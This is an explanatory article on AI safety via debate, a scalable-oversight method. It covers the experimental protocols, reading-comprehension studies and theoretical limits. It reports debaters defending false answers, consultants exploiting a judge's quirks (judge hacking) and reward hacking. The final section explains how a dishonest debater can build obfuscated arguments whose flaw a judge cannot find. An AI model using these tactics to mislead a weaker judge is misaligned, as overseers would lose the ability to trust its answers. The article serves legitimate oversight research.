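# AI safety via debate when debaters and judges can reason at length

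## How debate works and what reasoning models changed

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue against each other about a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which system is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed this as a training method in which the judge's verdict is the reward, so a system learns to give answers that stand up to an equally able opponent. Some AI researchers also use "debate" for a different technique, in which several models compare answers to raise their own accuracy and there is no weaker judge to persuade.

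### The oversight problem

Developers train most language models partly on human feedback. People grade or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. This works only if a person can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how far that condition holds. A person can label a photograph, so a model can learn to do it by imitation. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether the robot managed one. The hardest tasks have answers that a person can neither produce nor check, such as a very long proof with one subtle mistake. A second system could point the mistake out, but the person may not be able to tell whether the alleged mistake is real, and the same problem arises with every objection to an objection. Debate is a procedure built from this series of objections.

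The field calls the general problem scalable oversight. It can arise even when AI systems are not cleverer than people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Google DeepMind researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than a person can grade at the speed training needs. They expect developers to use the current generation of models to grade the next, which would make the grader weaker than the model it grades. Grading mistakes then do lasting damage because training reinforces whatever earned the reward, including convincing wrong answers.

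### The debate game

The simplest version of debate has two agents, usually called Alice and Bob. Both receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to raise its own chance of winning by lowering the other's. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour the agent that "said the most useful true thing". After training, the developer can stop the game after the opening answers and use those.

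Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she concedes and the judge rules for Bob. The agents attack each other's last argument instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather. An agent that changes its answer partway through loses. If Alice switched to Hawaii, for example, she would be conceding that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

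The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, usually far too large for the judge to read. A debate reduces the judge's work by following only one branch, and each agent has a strong incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur at a professional Go match, who could never have found the moves but can still count the score.

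The proposal in "AI safety via debate" rests on the conjecture that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the hope is that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The intuition is that a lie has to fit everything else the judge can check. For example, two debaters might look at a photograph that the judge cannot see, with each allowed to reveal a single pixel. The honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. The dishonest one, who has claimed the animal is a dog, must call it a blade of grass. But grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and every repair to the lie gives the honest debater another spot to question, until revealing one pixel is enough to show the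 judge who is right.

Irving and colleagues treat the conjecture as an empirical question, though an analogy with complexity theory supports it for perfect play. They describe how it could fail. An agent much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, which is one reason to have a single model play both sides. Judges may stick to what they already believe, or fail to follow a hundred-statement debate even though they understand any three consecutive statements.

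Later experiments have changed the rules of debate. Irving's agents choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Many experiments instead assign the debaters opposite answers, one of them false. Others use a proposer, which gives an answer, and a critic, which examines it; any turn after the first critique is a rebuttal. The judge decides whether the answer is correct. The incentives in this format differ between studies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post, the judge model votes eight times and the reward is split in proportion to the votes. If six votes favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose.

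### Consultancy and open consultancy

To find out what the opponent contributes, an experiment needs a comparison without one. The usual choice is consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The experimenters assign one AI system, the consultant, an answer to argue for, and half the time that answer is wrong. The judge questions the consultant and then decides which answer is right. A person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as this judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

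The coin flip starts debate and consultancy from even odds, which makes it easier to see how much useful information each one gives the judge. Otherwise, if a model were right 90 percent of the time, a judge could match that accuracy by always agreeing with it, without supervising anything. One of the debate experimenters offered this defence in reply to *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post by the researcher Fabien Roger, which argued that the standard baseline was too weak.

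In Roger's alternative, open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend, and its training reward is the probability the judge gives to that answer being correct. If true answers are easier to make convincing than false ones, the system should choose the true answer, even if it would prefer to deceive. Roger's argument relies on an assumption very close to debate's own conjecture, but without an opponent. Another reply to the post disputes this assumption. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of three is irrational and, in a separate session, an equally plausible proof that it is rational. In a debate, the judge would see both proofs and could accept only one.

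Open consultancy is the fairer baseline for debate, because a consultant assigned a false answer argues at a disadvantage, so debate shows rather little by outperforming it. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main baseline for this reason. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also used it to test whether a weak judge would accept a mistake that the stronger model had made on its own. They paired it with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would have given anyway and the other must oppose it.

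### Two ways to make a judge weaker

Debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters, so experimenters have to create that weakness somehow. Irving and colleagues, writing when most AI systems were worse than people at most tasks, suggested using an information gap, in which the debaters can see a source that the judge cannot and their extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens. The judge had only the question, the two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and a tool that marked which quotations really occurred in the story.

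When debaters and judge differ in capability, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at the task. Elasky and colleagues show the judge a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle together with the complete proposed answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses lay people and weaker models to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments.

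Debaters have to help the judge differently depending on whether the gap between them is one of information or capability. If the judge cannot see the story, a debater can help by supplying a fact, and one verified quotation may be enough. When the judge already has the whole problem in view, the critic has to show where the answer goes wrong, and the judge has to be able to follow the explanation. Very capable AI systems will presumably reason better than their overseers as well as have more information, so success across an information gap leaves much of the original problem unsolved. A judge who sees the whole problem could also answer without help, so debate has to improve on that unaided answer as well as on consultancy. The size of a capability gap is also harder to measure. Carro and colleagues infer it from general benchmark rankings, which may not match the skill that a particular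 question needs.

### Pressure to win

An experiment that only prompts two models to argue leaves out the pressure that training would apply. Best-of-n approximates that pressure with less compute than training and without changing the debater. It draws n candidate outputs from the debater and keeps the one that scores best with the judge, or with a model standing in for the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model produces outputs, another scores them, and training changes the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

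In both cases the score is only a proxy for being right. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward without doing the task correctly. Judge hacking is reward hacking in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors, such as a bias toward long answers or toward claims the judge already believed.

### Models that reason before they answer

Debaters could think in private before reasoning models existed. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a scratchpad that the other players could not read, and prompted them to use it. Reasoning models instead learn to think at length through training.

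*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one recipe. Its developers trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a program can check. The model had to write its reasoning between markers before giving its answer. Rewards depended on the format and the correctness of the final answer, not on the quality of the reasoning. As training went on, the reasoning grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark these turns, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study of DeepSeek's models. The developers did not use a model to grade these problems because they had found such graders vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.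 Debate's proponents want to use debate for tasks whose answers no program can check, where this way of avoiding a model grader is unavailable.

Reasoning at length may help both honest and dishonest debaters. A critic can now check an answer line by line, testing its suspicions and dropping those that fail, before writing anything the judge will see. A dishonest debater can likewise try several false versions of its case, discard those with obvious flaws, and prepare for likely objections. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so there is some precedent for both sides gaining at once. Speaking order matters too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the critic can tailor its attack to an existing answer, while the proposer must write an answer that will survive an attack it has not seen.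 Reasoning is also more useful to a debater that can choose its side. Roger notes that a long calculation with an unpredictable result is of little use to a debater with an assigned answer, since half the time it will support the opponent, whereas an open consultant can do the calculation before choosing which answer to defend.

The hardest case for the conjecture is the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate, even if both suspect it is there. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified the problem in 2020 in work on debates between people. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it as a chain of argument so long and complicated that the correct debater could not give a short, simple rebuttal. More time to reason lets a critic search more of the chain, but it also lets a proposer make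 the chain longer, and it is not clear in advance which effect is larger.

### Four meanings of "long"

The length of a debate can refer to the debaters' hidden reasoning, the visible argument, the number of turns or the judge's reasoning. Different studies vary different kinds of length, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

Hidden reasoning is the chain of thought that a model writes before answering, which neither the judge nor the opponent sees. In 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues let the critic reason privately at any length. They report that Wells and colleagues, in another training study that year, cut the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently because the problems would otherwise have been too easy.

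The visible argument is the text a debater shows the judge, and experimenters tend to limit its length strictly. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words a round and the consultant 300, so three rounds of either protocol came to at most 900 words. Carro and colleagues asked for no more than 100 words a turn to hold the attention of human judges. Kenton and colleagues used limits of 50, 100 and 150 words for critiques and rebuttals in their 2026 training experiments. A debater may therefore reason for thousands of tokens but have only one paragraph to present the result. A critic that finds a subtle error in its private reasoning must still get a weaker judge to see it within that limit.

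Extra turns let a debater answer what the other has just argued, which extra words alone cannot do. Kenton and colleagues compare a bare answer, an answer with a critique, and an answer with a critique and a rebuttal. Not every turn allows a reply, though. In many experiments both debaters write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds, so if they write their opening arguments that way, their first chance to reply is in the second round.

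Finally, the judge may give a verdict at once or work through the transcript first. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried both by changing the judge's prompt. They suggest that more thinking could hurt a weak judge's verdict, because the judge may rely on its own reasoning and disregard better reasoning already in the transcript.

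## Reading-comprehension experiments from 2022 to 2024

Most early tests of debate used questions about short stories. The experimenter knows the right answer to every question and can create an information gap by keeping the story from the judge. Two studies in 2022 found that debate made no difference to people's answers, but their judges could look at the text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 hid the story completely and found that debate beat consultancy by roughly ten points or more, at least when the debaters were skilled.

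### Hard questions about a story

All of these studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts that Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues compiled. The experimenters wanted questions that people couldn't answer by skimming. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, for example, they used questions that most people got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the text but everyone got right with unlimited time. Each question originally had four answers. The experimenters kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, so a guess would be right half the time. The stories are public-domain science fiction and average about 28,000 characters. In 91 percent of debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45 and 55 percent, so judges could tell almost nothing about the right answer from the question alone.

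Debaters support their claims with quotations from the story. Khan and colleagues checked these with a tool that required an exact match with the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and they told the judge to trust only quotations that passed. The tool did not check whether a quotation meant what the debater claimed.

In an example from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the question is about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters chasing them. Both arguments quote the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives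 unharmed. The reply correctly points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove this to a judge who has not read the story.

### Debates with the text open

In the earlier of the two 2022 experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to argue for answers chosen in advance. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge picked their answer, and it was five times larger for wrong answers because those are harder to defend. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could see the whole story.

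Over three rounds, the workers rotated through three conditions: the text alone, the text with the extracts, and the text with both the extracts and the arguments. No worker judged the same question under more than one condition. With the text alone, accuracy was between 62.5 and 70.2 percent, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. The extracts raised it to between 72.3 and 74.0 percent. Adding the arguments lowered it slightly, to between 67.7 and 71.7 percent. In a follow-up survey, about a quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments, and some had stopped reading them.

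One possible reason was that neither writer could answer the other. For the two-turn study, ten writers added counter-arguments, each aimed at a particular argument from the first study. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. With the text and all the extracts, judges were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, the figures were 72.2 and 20.7 percent. Parrish and colleagues then changed the scoring so that judges scored better by abstaining unless they were at least 75 percent sure. The error rate fell to about 13 percent with or without arguments. The arguments had no statistically significant effect under either scoring rule.

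The judges could search the text themselves, so these two studies did not test debate across a wide information gap. The comparison condition also included the extracts the debaters had chosen. The studies therefore measured what written argument adds to well-chosen quotations, and found that it added nothing.

### Skilled people and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the text at all. They recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8 percent of the story. A consultant got double these limits. The judge could question the speakers and chose when to stop.

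The experimenters scored judges with the formula log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately scores −1 after giving the correct answer a 50 percent chance, but about −4.3 after giving it only 5 percent, so confident mistakes lower the score much more than uncertainty does. The small penalty for each round discourages judges from asking for more rounds until they have seen most of the story.

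Judges were right in 84 percent of the 154 human debates and 74 percent of the 96 human consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, so judges in consultancies would have scored better under this formula by flipping a coin at the start. The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The experimenters also added consultancy partway through the study, after the mix of participants had changed.

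With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It seldom engaged with its opponent's case, and 35 percent of the material it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3 percent for people. It was also unconvincing when it defended false answers. Judges were right in 87 percent of those consultancies, compared with 60 percent when a human defended a false answer and 74 percent when GPT-4 defended the true one.

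Replacing a weak debater with a strong one raised accuracy by six points in debate and lowered it by six points in consultancy. Michael and colleagues found this encouraging, because debate would become more useful as AI systems improved if the pattern continued. But people and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides skill, and a comparison of two kinds of debater cannot establish a trend.

This study may have succeeded where the 2022 studies had failed because the debates could go on for longer, the judge could not read any of the story directly, and the judge could ask questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, cites this as Michael's own explanation.

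### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues built language-model debaters of varying strength to look for a trend. Their main experiment used GPT-4-Turbo on both sides. Twenty-one human judges answered 47 questions and were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 78 percent after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and answers were right 60 percent of the time, though on a different set of 24 questions. Model judges scored 76 percent with debate, 54 percent with consultancy and 48 percent with neither. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5 percent.

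Human judges also had a reasonable sense of when they were right. Excluding verdicts with less than 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions and raised accuracy to 94 percent. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy, even though judges could use the questions to direct the debate towards whatever was unclear.

**Measuring persuasion.** The experimenters defined persuasiveness by how often a debater won, with no reference to which answer was true. Two debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefited from having the easier answers. The experimenters then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If debaters 1 and 2 have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

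1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters, built from four language models, in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. A debater rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 76 percent of the time. These ratings can be calculated without an answer key, so a developer could use them to train systems on questions that nobody can answer.

The main method for making debaters more persuasive was best-of-n, in which the debater wrote up to 32 versions of each argument and used the one with the highest score. A model that could not see the story scored each version by estimating how likely it was to win over a judge, using a stock sentence in place of the opponent's argument. In another method, a model criticized a draft and the debater revised it in response. Best-of-n produced the more persuasive debaters, although GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16 versions.

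Every model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When two copies of the same model debated new questions, judges were more accurate if the model had a higher rating. Better debaters used longer quotations, and more of their quotations were genuine. Presumably this helps the honest side more because the story contains better evidence for the true answer, although a skilled dishonest debater can also find lines that seem to support the wrong answer when taken out of context.

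In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, so optimisation had more room to improve the false arguments. A judge facing a single consultant could not tell whether the argument was for a true or a false answer.

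Part of this decline follows from arithmetic. Suppose a judge believes the consultant a fraction *c* of the time when its answer is correct and a fraction *f* of the time when it is false. Half the assigned answers are false, so the consultant's win rate is (*c* + *f*)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (1 + *c* − *f*)/2. If *c* is already high, most further gains in win rate must come from raising *f*, which lowers accuracy. A consultant that always won would leave the judge at 50 percent. In debate, one debater's win is the other's loss and the judge's accuracy is the honest debater's win rate, so more persuasive debaters don't automatically lower accuracy. Accuracy could have risen or fallen as both debaters improved, so its rise in debate is more informative than its decline with a consultant.

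The evidence for this trend is weaker with human judges. In another test with 32 questions, people were less accurate when judging debates by two weaker models than when judging debates by GPT-4-Turbo. Their accuracy was very similar for the two weaker models, even though the models' Elo ratings differed by 139 points. Arnesen and colleagues also describe the trend in the original data as ambiguous for GPT-4-level debaters.

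### Short turns

Khan and colleagues limited the length of each turn because model judges preferred long arguments even when they were worse. When the same models wrote arguments of about 100, 200 and 300 words, the longer ones earned higher ratings. The experimenters asked for 100 words per turn and rejected turns shorter than roughly 70 words or longer than 150.

Argument length mattered less to human judges. One of the trials with these judges compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Their accuracy in debates stayed between 86 and 92 percent across all such trials.

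Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became markedly less accurate after the second. Khan and colleagues kept three rounds so that a debater could criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third. A debate of this length is short enough for a judge to consider as a whole and to compare every quotation with the claim it supports. The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments.

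### Training debaters to win

In 2023 Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude for single-turn debates. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Anthropic did not find that judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for two-turn debates. The model first learned to imitate transcripts from the Michael and Khan experiments, then debated copies of itself. At each turn, one debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate split into two branches that continued separately to a verdict. Each version was scored by the judge's average confidence at the ends of the branches that followed from it. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with a modified form of direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair.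 The standard form uses only which text was better, but theirs also used the gap between the two scores, so that narrow preferences had less influence than clear ones.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the experimenters had trained on human verdicts. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time, even before the consultants had any training in persuasion. The experimenters did not train the debaters to make the judge more accurate, or tell the debaters which answers were correct.

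On 433 test questions, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent over training. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. A consultant trained in the same way also became more convincing, but judge accuracy with the consultant showed no trend. The debater's speeches contained nearly twice as many quoted words after training as before. The consultant quoted less as training went on, and by the end 98 percent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

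The debaters' new skills also worked on a different judge. Their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the original judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the original judge's quirks. Facing an opponent during training seems to have made this less rewarding for debaters.

This is limited evidence about overseeing stronger systems, because the judge was a far more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was that they had read the story.

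### How much of the gain comes from quotations

A verified quotation gives the judge part of the text that the experimenters had hidden. Two debaters trying to win will together quote the most useful passages, and a judge could then answer the question from those passages without considering the arguments. If so, higher accuracy would be evidence that the judge had received more information, but not that lies are hard to defend under attack.

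There is good evidence that much of the judges' accuracy comes from quotations. Khan and colleagues tested a GPT-4-Turbo judge with quotations alone, arguments alone, and both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Including arguments helped the dishonest side, as the 2022 studies might have suggested. In a survey of Khan's human judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations.

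Arnesen and colleagues separated the possible sources of the gain more directly by adding two versions of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores one consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the experimenters average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants side by side, but neither consultant sees the other's speech. Judges were 68 percent accurate with ordinary consultancy, 72 percent with the ensembled version, 75 percent with the double version and 77 percent with debate. Seven of the nine percentage points between ordinary consultancy and debate therefore appear without either side replying to the other. Even the last two points may not come from rebuttal, because the consultants were trained differently from the debaters. Judges were also as accurate with one-turn debates, which allow no reply, as with two-turn debates. These results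 are hard to reconcile with the original argument for debate, which depends on the opponent's replies.

The amount of quoted text cannot be the whole explanation, however. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8 percent on average against 3.5 percent, yet their judges were less accurate. Accuracy depended on which lines the judge saw. In 52 percent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan's error analysis found the same problem in 74 percent of mistaken consultancies. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence without being asked.

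So competition helps, mainly by revealing evidence that one side would prefer to leave out. This is useful because many real questions depend on documents that a human overseer has no time to read. The benefit requires short pieces of evidence that a judge can trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation checker, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct.

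The benefit also shrinks when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 acted as both debaters and judge, with the same information throughout, and debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting the model on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2 did no better when it judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on tasks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Kenton and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that debate clearly helped on reading comprehension but not on most other tasks.

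### Speakers made to defend false answers

In these experiments, debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with model judges came in good part from the judge's readiness to believe the consultant, and had little to do with consultancy having one speaker. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that Khan's model judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Half the assigned answers were false, so a judge that believed true and false consultants equally often would score 50 percent, close to the 54 percent that Khan and colleagues recorded. The lead fell to nine points with Arnesen's retrained judge, and to two when the judge read two consultants together.

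The Michael, Khan and Arnesen studies did not include open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in March 2024, after the first two sets of experiments had finished. Their figures give some idea of what it might have shown. With access to the story, GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct answer 92.5 percent of the time. A judge who always accepted that choice would have been more accurate than Khan's human or model judges were after a debate, though the judge would not be overseeing the model.

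Arnesen's smaller model provides better evidence for debate. When asked which answer it would rather defend, an early version picked the correct one only 66 percent of the time, while judges in its debates were 77 percent accurate. The comparison is rough because the model was trained to defend answers, not choose them.

Assigning answers to debaters may also have made debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues found that models told to defend a false answer often conceded, because their earlier training had discouraged them from saying false things. Conceding reveals the right answer to the judge. The researchers rewrote their prompts to reduce this and recommended QuALITY partly because a long story offers enough ambiguous material to defend a false answer. Human debaters do not have this weakness, but Michael and colleagues warn that theirs may have missed dishonest strategies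 that would have worked.

In his talk, Michael points out that the experiments made the supervisor more accurate, whereas the aim of debate is to train models that give more accurate answers themselves. Arnesen's debaters learned to argue for whichever answer they received, so they had no opportunity to learn that telling the truth was the better choice.

### Debaters that reason at length

All of these experiments used language models that predate reasoning models. Training studies from 2026 include debaters trained to reason at length, but no one seems to have published a rerun of the hidden-story design with such debaters.

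Errors in the earlier experiments give some reason to expect debaters that can reason at length to do better. When human judges in Khan's study reached the wrong verdict after a debate, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67 percent of cases. It had often left out a line from the story that plainly supported the true answer or refuted one of its opponent's claims. In another 26 percent, the honest debater had not properly answered its opponent. A model that could search the story at length before writing might avoid both mistakes, but a dishonest opponent could use the same time to find misleading lines. The existing results don't show which side would gain more.

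A rerun would also have to check that the judge did not already know the story. Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had seen these public-domain stories in training. This did not affect their results, because their judges were human, but they warned that it could be a problem for experiments with AI judges. Khan's model judges scored 48 percent without any arguments, no better than guessing, so they were apparently not answering from memory. A newer judge would need to pass the same check before anyone could attribute its accuracy to the debate.

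## Theory: whether honesty stays easier to defend in long arguments

In the short-story experiments, the judge could read the whole debate, but the original case for debate was about arguments that nobody has time to read. Irving and colleagues supported that case with a proof about ideal debaters, and researchers have since worked out how much of the proof still holds when debaters have limited computing power. So far, an honest debater seems to keep an advantage when the argument would still hold despite a few mistakes, but the advantage can shrink to almost nothing when one hidden error would overturn the whole argument.

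### Settling a long argument by checking one step

Suppose Alice claims that a program prints "yes" after running for a billion steps. The judge has no time to rerun it. Alice states what the program's memory contains at the halfway point. If her claim is wrong, at least one half of the run, as she describes it, contains a mistake, and Bob picks the half to dispute. Alice then gives the memory contents halfway through that half, and Bob picks again. After 30 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

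If Alice is honest, both halves are correct every time, so Bob ends up disputing a step that she got right. If she is lying and Bob always picks the half with the mistake, the single step left at the end is wrong. Each extra round doubles the length of the run that a debate can settle.

Irving and colleagues stated the result in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Their judge works in polynomial time, so its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle the problems in the class NP by checking a single written proof, and everything in the class PSPACE by judging a debate between two perfect players. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponential time.

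Debaters could narrow a dispute in the same way on ordinary tasks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate between a debater who wrote a large change to a software project and another who reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The author traces through the function to defend it, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

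The judge in the 2018 proof may still have a lot to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little the judge needs to read. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the number of bits the judge must inspect, in the question or the transcript, to be sure of a correct verdict when the honest side plays well.

Suppose a calculation is laid out as a circuit of a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, which takes 20 bits, then Alice's values for its output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a circuit of *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, rounded up, so a billion gates would require only 33.

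Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to every problem that an efficient debate can decide. Alice works through the judge's calculation, Bob points to any step she got wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol could do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must inspect at least 20 bits, because with fewer, some bits could never be inspected, even if the judge chose each bit based on the ones before it.

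These results save the judge's time but not the debaters'. Alice still writes out a million values, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The verdict also depends on very few readings, so a judge who gets one wrong may get the whole debate wrong.

### One false claim among a hundred

Bob has the harder job in the halving game. He has to find out which of the two halves Alice describes contains the mistake, and that may take as much work as checking the entire run. The 2018 proof avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

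In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that the difficulty was serious in practice. They had been running debates between people, including many on physics problems, and had found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and settled on a meaning later. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that does not know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. But Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater could find.

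Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the answer to be true. Ninety-nine are true and one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows the answer is wrong because he worked it out another way. Under the rules he must pick one subclaim to dispute, so he has a 1 percent chance of picking the false one, and otherwise he loses. If Alice can hide the error again by splitting each subclaim into another 100, his chance falls to one in 10,000, and a third level reduces it to one in a million.

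Repeating the debate helps only when the argument is small. A 95 percent chance of finding the error at least once would take about 300 debates if the argument has one level of 100 subclaims, and about three million if it has three such levels.

Bob can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument with 100 true subclaims. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says an error is unlikely and another who says it is likely. The judge also cannot rely on a general impression that each step looks sound, because if each of 100 independent subclaims has a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37 percent. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step to favour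 the honest side.

Their example is RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors can pick some number *X* and say that none are below *X* and none are above it. One of these statements must be false. An opponent who could always tell which one is false could narrow the range until they found a factor, but the security of much modern encryption depends on factoring such numbers being infeasible.

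Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that factoring is unusually hard. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could build a hidden-flaw argument for every question they studied and saw no easy way to tell it from an honest one. To build such an argument, the debater starts with an answer that may be false and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After repeating this many times, a debater with a wrong answer will probably have several false subclaims that help support it, without knowing which ones are false.

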